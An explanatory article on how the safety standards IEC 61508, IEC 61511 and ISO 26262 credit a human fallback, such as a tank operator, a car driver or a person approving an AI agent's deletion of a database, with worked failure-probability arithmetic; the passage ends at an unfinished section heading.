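# Crediting a human fallback as part of a safety function

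## Safety functions, safety integrity levels and what it means to credit a person

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety, but thicker insulation on the motor does not, even though it guards against the same danger. The field's general standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Most of the safeguards it covers are chains of equipment made up of a sensor, some logic, and a valve or a brake. In some designs, one link is a person. A human fallback is a person whom a system calls on to deal with a hazard it cannot or may not handle itself, and escalation is passing the situation to that person. Whoever builds or runs such a system usually wants to count the human fallback when showing that the risk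 is low enough. Whether they may do so, and how much credit they may claim, depends on ideas that engineers developed mainly for hardware.

Three cases illustrate most of the issues. In the first, a ship pumps petrol into a storage tank ashore. When the level passes a set mark, an alarm sounds in a control room, and an operator has to stop the transfer before the tank overflows. In the second, a car driving itself along a motorway reaches roadworks it cannot handle and signals the person in the driving seat to take the wheel. In the third, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, stops before deleting a database and asks a person to approve.

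In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield terminal in England overflowed, the vapour ignited, and the fire burned for several days. The regulator and the industry then wrote guidance on how to credit the safeguards on such tanks, including people.

### Hazards, safety functions and demands

In IEC 61508, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A deleted database is a borderline case under that definition, but a basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) allows engineers to use the standard's method where a failure would mainly cost money.

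A safety function is an action meant to reach or keep a safe state for one specific hazardous event. A safe state is a condition of the equipment or process in which the risk from the hazard is tolerable. The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its safety function is that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, a switch must cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. The safe state is the stopped blade. How reliably the function must work is a separate requirement, called its safety integrity, which depends on how bad the injury would be and how often people lift the cover.

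The petrol tank also has a clear safe state, in which the flow has stopped. The safe state is harder to define for a car at speed, because some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment, and engineers disagree about whether handing control to a driver achieves a safe state.

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guideline on machine controls, allows engineers to count only the events in which harm would follow if the function did nothing, which may be fewer than the events that trigger it. The difference can be large for a person who approves an agent's actions. If the agent sends 50 requests on each of 250 working days a year, and one request in a thousand would do harm if approved, the approver answers 12,500 requests a year but faces 12.5 demands.

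### From failure on demand to accident frequency

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function fails dangerously when it has to act. Its main use is in a single multiplication:

accident frequency = demand frequency × PFD

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), by an employee of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for a Buncefield-type terminal. Staff fill tanks 50 times a year, and about once in 200 fills they open the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full. That makes 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 demands a year, or one overflow every four years if nothing else intervenes. If the alarm and its operator together have a PFD of 0.1, the frequency falls to 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 a year, or one overflow in 40 years. The risk reduction factor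 is one divided by the PFD, which here is 10, so overflows become ten times rarer. Omron's help page *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC's own explanations, instead uses "risk reduction factor" for the inverse ratio, which is the PFD itself.

The multiplication is valid only if the event that creates the demand leaves the safety function intact. This tank's alarm reads the same gauge that controls filling, so a stuck gauge both overfills the tank and silences the alarm. Chambers correctly enters a PFD of 1 for that event.

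A safety function can also fail in more than one way. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, distinguishes a function that does not act, one that acts with too little effect, and one that acts wrongly and creates a new danger, and proposes a single figure to cover all three. This is a good rule for a person, because people can fail in all these ways. An operator can miss the alarm, reach the valve too late, or close the valve on the wrong tank, and a startled driver can brake hard in front of a lorry. A figure that covers only failure to respond understates the person's probability of failure.

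### Safety integrity levels

IEC sorts the required reliability of safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 1 is the lowest. Fowler takes the figures for the two failure measures below from the 2010 edition of the standard, and the risk reduction factors follow from the PFDs.

| SIL | PFD (low demand mode) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous mode) |
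|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | more than 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The 2010 edition is still the one in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of the third.

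The choice of scale depends on how often demands come. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the 2010 rule. A function that acts only on demand is in low demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if they come more often. A function that keeps the equipment safe as part of its normal running is in continuous mode.

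The two scales meet at one demand a year, where the line is drawn. At that rate, a safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 allows 0.1 accidents a year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, almost exactly the upper limit of SIL 1 on the hourly scale. When demands are more frequent, the PFD alone makes the safeguard look better than it is.

This matters for people who have to answer often. HSE guidance on control systems puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at 0.1 in a well-designed system, and at no better than 0.01 where the designers have taken exceptional care. A PFD of 0.01 would be at the good end of SIL 1 in low demand mode, but the approver, with 12.5 demands a year, is not in that mode. Even at 0.01, harmful approvals would occur 0.125 times a year, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is too often for SIL 1.

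A SIL applies to a whole safety function. According to a note in the 2010 definitions, which Fowler quotes, it is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component. Strictly, then, an operator cannot be SIL 1, but a function that includes an operator can meet SIL 1. The standard also requires more rigour in specification, design and testing at higher levels.

### Random failures, systematic failures and people

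That extra work has to do with how equipment fails. A random hardware failure comes from wear or other degradation. Nobody can predict when a given relay will stick, but a large population of relays sticks at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a specification mistake or a software bug, and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design or the procedure. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the original text of the definitions, every failure of a safety-related system is one of these two types, and only random failures allow accurate statistics.

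In the draft third edition, which it circulated for a vote, IEC (2025) acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. A developer who has met all the requirements for a safety function may still claim the function's target figure. A SIL claim therefore rests on a calculation about hardware and evidence of disciplined work.

An operator's missed alarm is not a random hardware failure, because no component has worn out, and it is not quite a systematic failure either. According to a note to the 1997 definition, engineers can bring on a systematic failure by simulating its cause, but the same operator at the same screen may answer an alarm one day and miss it the next. The literature classifies human error inconsistently. The 1997 notes include human error in specification, design and operation among the causes of systematic failure, and the ILO Encyclopaedia,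 the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety at work, also counts operators' faulty data entry as systematic. IEC's 2004 guide lists human error as a separate cause, alongside random hardware failures, systematic hardware failures and software errors.

People are best understood as failing both randomly and systematically. Slips and lapses occur at some rate, which analysts estimate as a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. But if the tank overflows four minutes after the alarm and the valve is a six-minute walk away, every operator will fail every time, and an average error rate for attentive operators won't show this. An assessor therefore needs both a failure probability, as for a relay, and a review of the displays, procedures and training, as for software.

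### The standards that descend from IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies directly where an industry has no standard of its own, and IEC committees are supposed to build on its first four parts when they write one. CENELEC (2007), the European committee for electrical standards, lists IEC 61511, for process plants such as refineries, among the sector versions. IEC 61511 keeps the SILs and calls the chain of sensor, logic and valve a "safety instrumented system". ISO 26262 adapts the scheme to road vehicles and replaces the SILs with four automotive levels, ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers derive the level from the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the driving situation, and controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once the hazardous event occurs. They therefore consider the driver before anyone has designed a safeguard. For an AI agent's approval step, an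 assessor has to use IEC 61508 itself, which fits imperfectly, since the draft third edition names only two of its three classes of AI software as within scope.

### What credit means

Crediting a safeguard means counting its risk reduction toward the total, so the others need to provide less. Process engineers do this in a layer of protection analysis, where a protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident without help from the others. They multiply the frequency of each cause by the PFD of every layer they may credit and compare the result with a target. Any remaining gap determines the SIL of the next safeguard.

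The Chambers worksheet for the petrol tank shows how much can depend on a person. It lists five causes of overfilling and three layers of protection: the control-room operator who answers the alarm, a second operator who independently checks the level in the field, and an automatic trip. Each layer gets a PFD of 0.1 where it can act. The alarm layer cannot be given a lower PFD because its gauge does not conform to IEC 61511. After allowing for the chance of still weather and of ignition, Chambers arrives at 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ explosions a year against a target of 10⁻⁷. Meeting the target requires one more safeguard with a PFD of 4.56 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2.

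Without credit for the control-room operator, the same sheet gives a required PFD of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. If neither that operator nor the field operator is credited, the required PFD is 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. Crediting two people who each fail one time in ten allows the equipment's PFD to be roughly a hundred times higher. Chambers warns against using these input figures anywhere else, but the arithmetic works the same way at any site.

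Suppose the company builds the SIL 2 safeguard exactly to its required PFD, but the control-room operator misses half the alarms, more than the credit assumed. Explosions then happen about 4.3 times as often as the target allows, even though all the equipment meets its specification.

HSE (2016) gives no credit to an operator layer that is not independent of the other layers. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims a risk reduction factor above 10 for an alarm and its operator must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system. In *The Use of an Operator as a SIL 1 Component*, Derbyshire (2023) does not accept that a person can be part of such a system and would credit the operator only as a separate means of risk reduction.

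Anyone who claims credit for a human fallback, or judges such a claim, has to answer these questions:

1. Do IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 let a person form part of a safety function, and on what terms?
2. If the system is a road vehicle, where does ISO 26262 count the driver: in rating the hazard, or as part of the safeguard?
3. Is the equipment in a safe state once the person has been called, or has the hazard only changed hands? What happens if nobody answers?
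4. Which steps make up the whole response, from detecting the problem to the last valve or brake, and what do their failures add up to?
5. How often does the person fail at this task, and what test or estimate supports the figure?
6. What makes the figure worse in service, such as a fault that takes out the alarm along with the process, a heavy workload, or alarms so rare that nobody expects them?
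7. If an AI system decides when to call, how often does it carry on when it should have called?
8. When the request comes from an AI system, do people examine it before they approve?

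## What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 say about a person in the loop

IEC 61508 lets a person be part of a safety function, but it gives very little guidance on designing that person's part. The permission is in a note to the definition of "safety-related system", meaning a system that carries out safety functions, in clause 3.4.1 of Part 4. IEC repeats it in a note to the scope of Part 1: "a person can form part of a safety-related system". According to the same note, the document does not consider in detail the related human factors requirements, which concern how people interact with equipment and with their work.

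That warning matters as much in an assessment as the permission does. Part 2 sets requirements for hardware and Part 3 for software, but no part does the same for people. If the owner of the petrol tank wants to include the control-room operator in a safety function, Part 2 specifies what evidence to collect for the level sensor, but the owner has to look elsewhere to find out how loud the alarm should be, how many other alarms one person can handle at once, or how much time the response needs.

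Specialists had noticed this gap by 2001, when a research report listed in HSE's guidance on operator response proposed a framework for addressing human factors in IEC 61508. The third edition will narrow the gap only a little. The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in 2025 keeps the note and limits the human factors requirements to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance. In that early stage, engineers work out what can go wrong, how often, and how bad the result would be. They have to consider that someone may open the wrong valve, but IEC 61508 has no detailed requirements for the engineer who later lays out the alarm screen.

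IEC closed the vote on the final draft of Part 1 on 13 November 2026 and still listed the edition as in development then. Its summary of changes for the final text has the same limit on human factors requirements as the 2025 draft. The one new item is more detailed requirements on people's competence, which may matter for operators as well as engineers. In Part 4, IEC has added or changed definitions for software tools, AI software, diagnostics and the independence of the people who check the work. Its summary lists no change to the status of a person in a safety-related system, so a company that designs around a human fallback now can expect the standard to keep allowing it.

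The 2025 draft of Part 4 also has an entry for human error, which IEC defines as a discrepancy between the action a person took or omitted and the intended or required action. This covers the operator who misses the alarm and the one who closes the wrong valve. Because of the words "or required", it also covers an approver who clicks "approve" as intended but thereby lets an AI agent delete the wrong database, an error that a count of slips alone would omit.

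### Three roles for the same person

IEC 61511 is more specific, because process plants have long relied on operators who answer alarms. Part 2 gives guidance on applying Part 1, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) reproduces the 2003 edition of Part 2 unchanged. Clause 8.2.1 covers operators in three roles: as a cause of demands, as a protection layer ahead of the automatic system, and as an element inside the safety function. The operator at the petrol tank could fill any of these roles.

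An operator can cause a demand by opening the valves to the wrong tank, which Chambers puts at 0.25 demands a year. Clearer valve labels would make the plant safer by lowering that rate, but they would not change the PFD of any safeguard. Clause 8.2.1 lets the analyst judge which operator errors to list as causes. An analyst can often leave an error out if staff need a permit for the action or if a lock prevents anyone from doing it by accident. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* gives an example with an initiating event that occurs 0.1 times a year. That rate determines how much risk reduction the plant needs, but it is not used in the PFD calculation for the automatic function.

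As a protection layer, the operator responds to the alarm by stopping the transfer before the level reaches the automatic trip. Only 0.025 demands a year then reach the trip, which is still available if the operator fails. IEC sets conditions on this use, including limits on sharing a sensor with the control system or the trip. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists acknowledging an alarm, adjusting a valve and manually starting a standby pump as interventions that may earn this kind of credit. Acknowledging an alarm should not earn credit by itself, because the tank keeps filling until someone stops the flow.

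When the operator is an element of the safety function, the function can close the valve only if the operator responds to the alarm. The function's PFD therefore includes the operator's error probability.

An analyst who confuses these roles can count the same person twice. Suppose a company runs twenty such tanks and finds in its records that the level reaches the trip point about once every two years across all of them, or 0.025 times a year per tank. That rate already includes the effect of the operators, who stopped nine transfers out of ten before the trip had to act. If the analyst multiplies 0.025 by the alarm layer's PFD of 0.1, the result is 0.0025 demands a year, a tenth of the trip's actual demand rate. Clause 8.2.1 calls for analysts to record any credit they take for human intervention, which helps reviewers catch this error.

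The same roles apply when an AI agent asks a person for approval. A user whose vague instruction sends the agent to the wrong database has caused a demand. If a separate program refuses to delete protected databases no matter who approves, the approver is a protection layer ahead of that program. If no safeguard follows the approval, the approver is part of the safety function, and every harmful approval is a failure of that function.

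### The tenfold threshold

Under clause 8.2.1, a company may claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an operator's response to an alarm without complying with IEC 61511. If it claims more, it must design the whole system to Part 1 of that standard. The system then consists of the sensor that detects the hazardous condition, the presentation of the alarm, the operator's response, and the equipment the operator uses to end the hazard.

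Even for a smaller claim, the company should have a written description of the response to the alarm, the operator must have enough time to carry it out, and the company must be able to ensure that the operator will be trained for it. The speed and complexity of the task limit the credit further. An operator who cannot reach the valve in time provides no risk reduction, even with a written procedure.

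Above the threshold, the operator is subject to the same requirements as the hardware. Someone independent of the project team has to assess the function at least once before the hazard is present. The company also has to check periodically whether failures and demands are more frequent than it assumed. If they are, it may need to change the design or raise the SIL. Under the guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, an auditor may have to judge whether an operator's training produced the required competence, as well as whether it took place.

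A risk reduction factor of ten is the bottom of the SIL scale, so any larger claim is a claim to at least SIL 1. IEC 61508 sets a similar limit by excluding from its scope an electronic system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1 reliability. Human reliability does not change abruptly at this limit. An operator who misses one alarm in nine is about as good a safeguard as one who misses one in eleven, but only the second can support a claim above ten.

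This makes a claim of exactly 10 attractive, because it is the most a company can claim without the extra work. Where both operators in the Chambers worksheet can act, together they provide as much risk reduction as the best SIL 1 function, but neither claim is large enough for IEC 61511 to apply. The combined claim is sound if the two people work independently, and an assessor should ask for evidence that they do.

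The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, restricts this stacking where the layers run through the plant's ordinary control system, as many alarms do. Derbyshire (2016) explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* that if the control system does not conform to IEC 61511, a company may claim at most one protection layer from it against an event that the control system started, and at most two against any other event. The new edition also removed a small inconsistency. In the first edition, Part 1 allowed a control system a factor below 10, while the guidance on operators allowed up to 10. The second edition allows a control system up to 10, which Derbyshire notes companies were commonly claiming anyway.

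A claim made now should cite the 2016 text, since IEC (2026) lists the 2016 editions of all three main parts as current. In Britain, HSE refers to the 2017 British version of the second edition and uses the same threshold as under the first.

### Two classes of alarm in British practice

HSE has turned the threshold into a classification that its specialist inspectors use at onshore and offshore major-hazard sites. The classification excludes alarms that concern only equipment reliability or product quality. An alarm that a company credits with reducing the risk of a major accident belongs to one of two classes.

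| | Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | Safety instrumented alarm function |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction factor claimed | up to 10 | more than 10 |
| PFD | 0.1 or higher | below 0.1 |
| Treated as | low integrity instrumented safety function | safety instrumented system |
| Reference for the whole function | HSE's own guidance for low integrity functions | BS EN 61511, the British version of IEC 61511 |

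Both classes are what alarm engineers call highly managed alarms, which need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones. In both, the function has to include the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response, and the valve or other equipment the operator uses. This goes a little further than the IEC clause, which lists those parts only for claims of a factor above 10. In Britain, a company that claims a factor of 5 for an alarm therefore has to account for the valve and the cable between it and the panel.

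HSE states that BS EN 61511 allows a safety instrumented system to include an operator who takes the appropriate action when an alarm sounds. HSE does not set a reliability figure for that operator, and it leaves human reliability analysis to specialists because the methods are easy to misuse. It also excludes operator errors that start an accident, so its classes apply to people only as safeguards. More specific guidance takes precedence where it exists, as it does for Buncefield-type storage tanks.

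### The dispute over the SIL 1 operator

Tanks of that kind were the subject of a direct argument over whether a person can be part of a safety instrumented system. The UK Petroleum Industry Association, a trade body for oil refiners, had drawn up minimum requirements for treating an operator as part of a SIL 1 function that prevents overfilling, and built a self-assessment tool from them. The consultancy Human Reliability Associates evaluated the tool with the association's support. Embrey and Henderson presented the results in *An Independent Evaluation of the UK Process Industry Gap Analysis Tool* at the Hazards XXIII conference in November 2012.

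They found that the tool mixed questions about general excellence in process safety with questions about answering an alarm, and they split it in two. The alarm half became the Gap Analysis Tool, a spreadsheet of yes/no questions covering the response from sensor to valve. The sensor, the alarm and the valve have to meet IEC 61511 like any other hardware. The questions about the person cover noticing the alarm, deciding and acting, and confirming that the action worked.

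The preconditions are strict. A single response at a control panel has to start the function, and the company should specify it in advance. The operator must not need to ask for advice or use knowledge of how the plant operates to work out what is wrong. If the operator may choose between actions, there should be no more than five, with a checklist at the panel where feasible. Later questions concern working conditions, such as whether someone is always near enough to respond, even during meal breaks, and whether operators feel free to stop a transfer when stopping it costs money.

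These conditions reduce the operator's job to little more than pressing a particular button when a particular alarm sounds. That is sensible for a tank, where the safe action is always the same, but the role of a "SIL 1 operator" is far from other kinds of human fallback. Someone who decides whether an AI agent should delete a database, for example, would fail the conditions because they have to make a diagnosis.

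Embrey and Henderson checked the tool's coverage at two refineries. Process safety specialists and panel operators with more than 20 years' experience reviewed its list of factors at one, and a human factors specialist and two experienced operators reviewed it at the other. Neither group could name a missing factor. This is fair evidence that the list is complete, but it does not show that sites with good answers miss fewer alarms. The tool does not convert its answers into a PFD, and Embrey and Henderson point out that a site could answer no to some questions and still be within the SIL 1 range. They also tried estimating the probability from operators' own judgements, but the results were inconsistent.

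Andrew Derbyshire, then a safety consultant at Det Norske Veritas, which certifies and advises on industrial safety, rejected the whole idea of crediting a person as part of a safety function. He argued in a set of slides that functional safety is about risk reduction by an autonomous system. IEC 61511 defines a safety instrumented system as any combination of sensors, logic solvers (the part that decides when to act) and final elements such as valves. In his view, no functional safety standard allows a company to replace any of these with a person. The slide file dates from 2023, but the slides themselves must be from about 2012 or 2013, because they reply to the conference paper and compare the first edition of IEC 61511 with a 2012 draft of the second.

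Derbyshire accepts that an operator may interact with the system, for example by receiving notice of a fault or by bypassing the system. An operator may also count as a separate means of risk reduction, if independent enough. Derbyshire objects to counting the operator within the system's SIL, which could give the industry a false sense of security. The slides end with a recommendation that the 61508 Association send the trade body a letter of disapproval.

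Part of the disagreement comes from two similar terms. In IEC 61511 a safety function is the general aim, such as keeping the pressure in a vessel below 100 bar, and several different kinds of layer may achieve it together. A safety instrumented function is more specific, such as closing a certain valve within five seconds when the pressure reaches 100 bar. It has a SIL, and one safety instrumented system carries it out. The trade body's requirements blur the two terms by referring to a "SIL1 safety function". Nobody disputes that an operator can contribute to a safety function, but Embrey and Henderson also describe the operator as a component of the safety instrumented system, and Derbyshire rejects that claim.

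The standard's text goes against Derbyshire on that claim. The slides quote a note to the definition of a safety instrumented system that begins "When a Human action is a part of an SIS". The note requires the company to specify the availability and reliability of that action and include them in the performance calculations. It would have no purpose if human action could never be part of such a system, and IEC kept it almost unchanged in the 2012 draft. Clause 8.2.1 is more explicit. It places the human response between the alarm and the final equipment, where a logic solver would otherwise be. The word "autonomous" does not appear in the definition that Derbyshire quotes.

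Derbyshire has a better case on other points. The definition lists only equipment, and human action is covered in a note and a volume of guidance, so a reader could fairly conclude that IEC regards it as an exception. Derbyshire is also right to object to the phrase "SIL 1 component", since a SIL belongs to a whole function. The Gap Analysis Tool is more consistent with this than the title of its evaluation, because one of its last questions is whether the whole function meets SIL 1.

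The tool's main weakness is that it provides no figure for answering that question. A company needs a PFD for the sensor, the operator and the valve together, and the note in IEC 61511 calls for the operator's reliability to be included in that calculation. A refinery could answer every question about its people correctly and still not know whether it has a SIL 1 function. The evaluation also does not settle the dispute over the standard, because Embrey and Henderson did not examine whether IEC 61511 allows operators in a SIL 1 function. This was taken as given in the evaluation's terms of reference.

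Even on Derbyshire's reading, people affect the SIL calculation. The slides include repair times among an operator's interactions with the system. When a safety instrumented system detects a fault in one of its own sensors, it is less reliable until someone repairs the sensor, and how soon that happens depends on whether an operator notices the warning and acts on it.

For most claims the two readings give the same result, because both let a company credit the tank's operator as a separate layer with a factor of up to 10. They differ on larger claims, such as a factor of 50, which would mean one overflow every 200 years instead of every 40. If Derbyshire were right, no operator could justify that factor, because a claim that large would have to meet a standard with no place for operators. Under the text of IEC 61511 and HSE's guidance, a company can make the claim if the sensor, alarm, operator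 and valve together have a PFD of 0.02 and it designs and maintains the whole chain to the standard. By HSE's figures for operators, reaching 0.02 would take close to exceptional care in the design.

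## How ISO 26262 counts the driver

Under ISO 26262, engineers can credit a car driver as a human fallback without estimating a human error probability. They can do this at two stages. When they rate a hazard, they judge what share of drivers would avoid the harm by themselves, and a high share lowers the requirements on the equipment. When they design the safeguards, they can count a warning to the driver as a safety mechanism, the standard's term for a technical measure that detects faults and controls their effects. An assessor has to check both stages, because engineers can easily credit the same reaction twice.

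### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles malfunction, according to its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The analysis starts from a hazardous event, meaning a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as steering that fails on a motorway bend. Engineers give each event three ratings. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how common the situation is, with E4 for situations that take up more than a tenth of average driving time. Controllability, the rating that involves the driver, runs from C0 to C3.

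Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide for users of safety analysis software, defines controllability in terms of the timely reactions of "the persons involved", who can include a cyclist who swerves or a following driver who brakes. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it more narrowly, mentioning only the driver. The difference matters little for a steering fault in an ordinary car, but when nobody is at the wheel, only other road users can react.

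The classes and their percentages come from Part 3 of the standard, as does the table that converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). For the worst combination of severity and exposure, S3 and E4, the conversion is:

| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm | Required level at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | controllable in general | practically all | no ASIL |
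| C1 | simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | normally controllable | 90% or more | ASIL C |
| C3 | difficult to control or uncontrollable | less than 90% | ASIL D |

The required ASIL drops one level from C3 to C2 and another from C2 to C1, and it disappears at C0. The hardware targets in Part 5 limit dangerous random failures to below 10⁻⁸ an hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ an hour for ASIL C and ASIL B. A system with a C2 hazard may therefore fail ten times as often as one with a C3 hazard. If drivers recover from nine failures in ten, harm still occurs about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If they recover from only half, harm occurs five times as often, even though the hardware meets its target. Moving from C2 to C1 leaves the hardware limit unchanged but relaxes the development requirements.

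The percentage counts people who can usually avoid harm, so it is not a PFD. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard as saying that, for C2, 90% or more of people "are usually able to avoid harm". Those people can still fail sometimes. If 90% of drivers succeeded 95 times in 100 and the others never did, 14.5% of events would end in harm, and the hazard would still qualify as C2.

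C1 assumes that 99% of ordinary drivers cope, which looks generous because HSE allows control-room operators a failure probability as low as 0.01 only in a system designed with exceptional care. The comparison is a little unfair to drivers, because someone who is already steering feels a fault through the wheel and corrects it with a movement they make all day, whereas an operator has to notice an alarm among other work. This reasoning applies only if the person is already driving.

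The credit for the driver can be large enough to remove a hazard from the standard's requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how this works in cars where the driver is always the fallback. The designers limit how hard the system can steer, brake or accelerate, so that no failure can overwhelm the driver. A moderate steering movement may still make the car drift out of its lane, but the driver will probably manage that, so engineers might rate the hazard C1. According to the paper, the result is usually QM (quality management), which means ordinary development practice is enough and no ASIL applies.

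A hazard rated S3 and E4 still gets ASIL B at C1, so it reaches QM only if its severity or exposure rating is also lower. An assessor who sees QM next to a potentially fatal hazard should therefore look at all three ratings. To check that drivers cope, the paper relies on ISO 21448, a companion standard for dangers that arise without any fault.

### Loss of steering assistance

Electric power steering shows how the two credits fit together. Becker describes a project in which Volpe, a US transport research centre, worked with the road safety agency NHTSA on example safety concepts for this system and for steer-by-wire, in which electronics carry the driver's steering commands. In electric power steering, a motor's force is mechanically added to the driver's, so if the motor stops, the driver can still steer, but the wheel is heavier. Pure steer-by-wire has no such mechanical path, so no driver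 can control the car after a total failure.

Suppose the motor cuts out as a car enters a tight bend on a country road, where it could cross into oncoming traffic. The engineers rate the severity S3. They assume that bends like this make up more than a tenth of driving time, so they rate the exposure E4. In track tests, 95% of drivers stay in their lane, which gives C2 and a requirement of ASIL C. In a heavier car, where only 85% have the strength or speed to stay in their lane, the same fault would be C3 and need ASIL D. These numbers are invented, but in a real test, a sample of young, strong drivers could lower the requirement by a level.

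The engineers now add a monitor that detects the motor fault, turns on a warning lamp and sounds a chime. The chime adds little in the bend, because the driver feels the wheel go heavy at about the same time. The warning is more useful in the next few minutes, because it gives the driver a reason to slow down before the next bend and to have the car repaired.

The two credits can overlap. ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate the hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms. If the warning chime sounded during the test that produced the 95%, the rating already includes its benefit. Counting the chime again as a safety mechanism would use the same driver reaction to justify both a lower ASIL and the measures that satisfy it. The test for the rating should run without the chime, and a separate test should measure how much the chime improves drivers' responses.

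### The warning as a safety mechanism

ISO (2018) defines a safety mechanism as a technical solution that deals with faults or failures to keep the system working as intended, or to reach or maintain a safe state (definition 3.142). The second note to the definition gives credit to a warning. Under this note, the mechanism either puts or keeps the system in a safe state, or warns the driver, who "is expected to control the effect" of the failure. The functional safety concept, the document that assigns safety requirements to parts of the design, must include any such expectation.

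ISO 26262's definition of a safety mechanism includes the warning but not the driver. In HSE's classification of alarms, the safety function runs from the sensor through the operator to the valve, and each part needs evidence. Under ISO 26262, the lamp and its electronics can have an ASIL, but the driver cannot, because an ASIL applies only to systems and their elements. The definition says the driver "is expected to" respond, but it sets no figure for how often the driver must do so.

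The note can easily be used to justify too much. A reader who looked only at the hardware would accept a warning with flawless electronics, even if few drivers understood it. An assessor should ask what the concept expects the driver to do, how soon, and what evidence shows that drivers do it. The note also leaves open whether the car is safe between the warning and the driver's reaction, because it presents alerting the driver as an alternative to reaching a safe state.

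ISO 26262 also credits drivers with noticing faults. A latent fault is one that no safety mechanism detects and that the driver does not perceive within a set time. It is dangerous because it can go unnoticed until another fault occurs. If the failure of a backup part makes the steering vibrate, the driver may notice, in which case the fault is not latent. This small credit applies only while the driver is holding the wheel.

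The 2018 edition is the latest published. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, gives the third edition's expected publication date as the second quarter of 2028. It lists driver monitoring and "mode confusion", where a driver is unsure who is driving, among the gaps the committees need to address. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 3, which contains the hazard rating, as a working draft with a new title. A project starting now should use the 2018 definitions and expect the rules on handover to change during the car's life.

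### When the driver is not driving

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a scale of driving automation that separates cars by who performs the fallback. At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the vehicle performs its own fallback within its operating conditions, and nobody inside has to respond.

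*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that a partially automated system may be "fail-silent", meaning it can stop working when it fails, because the driver is supervising and can act as the backup. At higher levels of automation, the system has to be "fail-operational" and keep driving after a failure until it reaches a safe state, which requires redundant steering, brakes, sensors and control algorithms. A car maker that lets the driver look away therefore has to replace part of the human fallback with hardware.

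A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has about 0.9 metres on each side. If a fault makes it drift sideways at one metre a second, it crosses the line in under a second. A driver with both hands on the wheel may correct this almost without thinking, but a level 3 user who is reading has to notice a signal, look up, work out what is wrong and find the wheel. The cautious controllability rating for that user is C3, whatever the rating for the same fault in a car without automation.

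*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* reaches a similar conclusion for levels 4 and 5 (a level 5 car drives itself everywhere). It argues that the classes cannot apply directly because they presuppose an attentive driver. It would keep the idea of a probability of avoiding harm but replace the driver's reaction with "transferability", the system's own fallback capability, and "predictability", how well people outside can anticipate the car. In a thesis on automated driving, Monkhouse also sees a need to re-examine controllability when people and systems share control.

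The diagnosis is right, though the problem starts earlier, at level 3, where the driver may not be attentive. The proposed remedy has a drawback, because engineers design the vehicle's fallback capability. If they include it in the hazard rating, a good fallback lowers the ASIL, and they may then develop the fallback itself to that lower level. The rule that engineers rate hazards without counting safety mechanisms prevents this.

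### UN Regulation 157, from request to standstill

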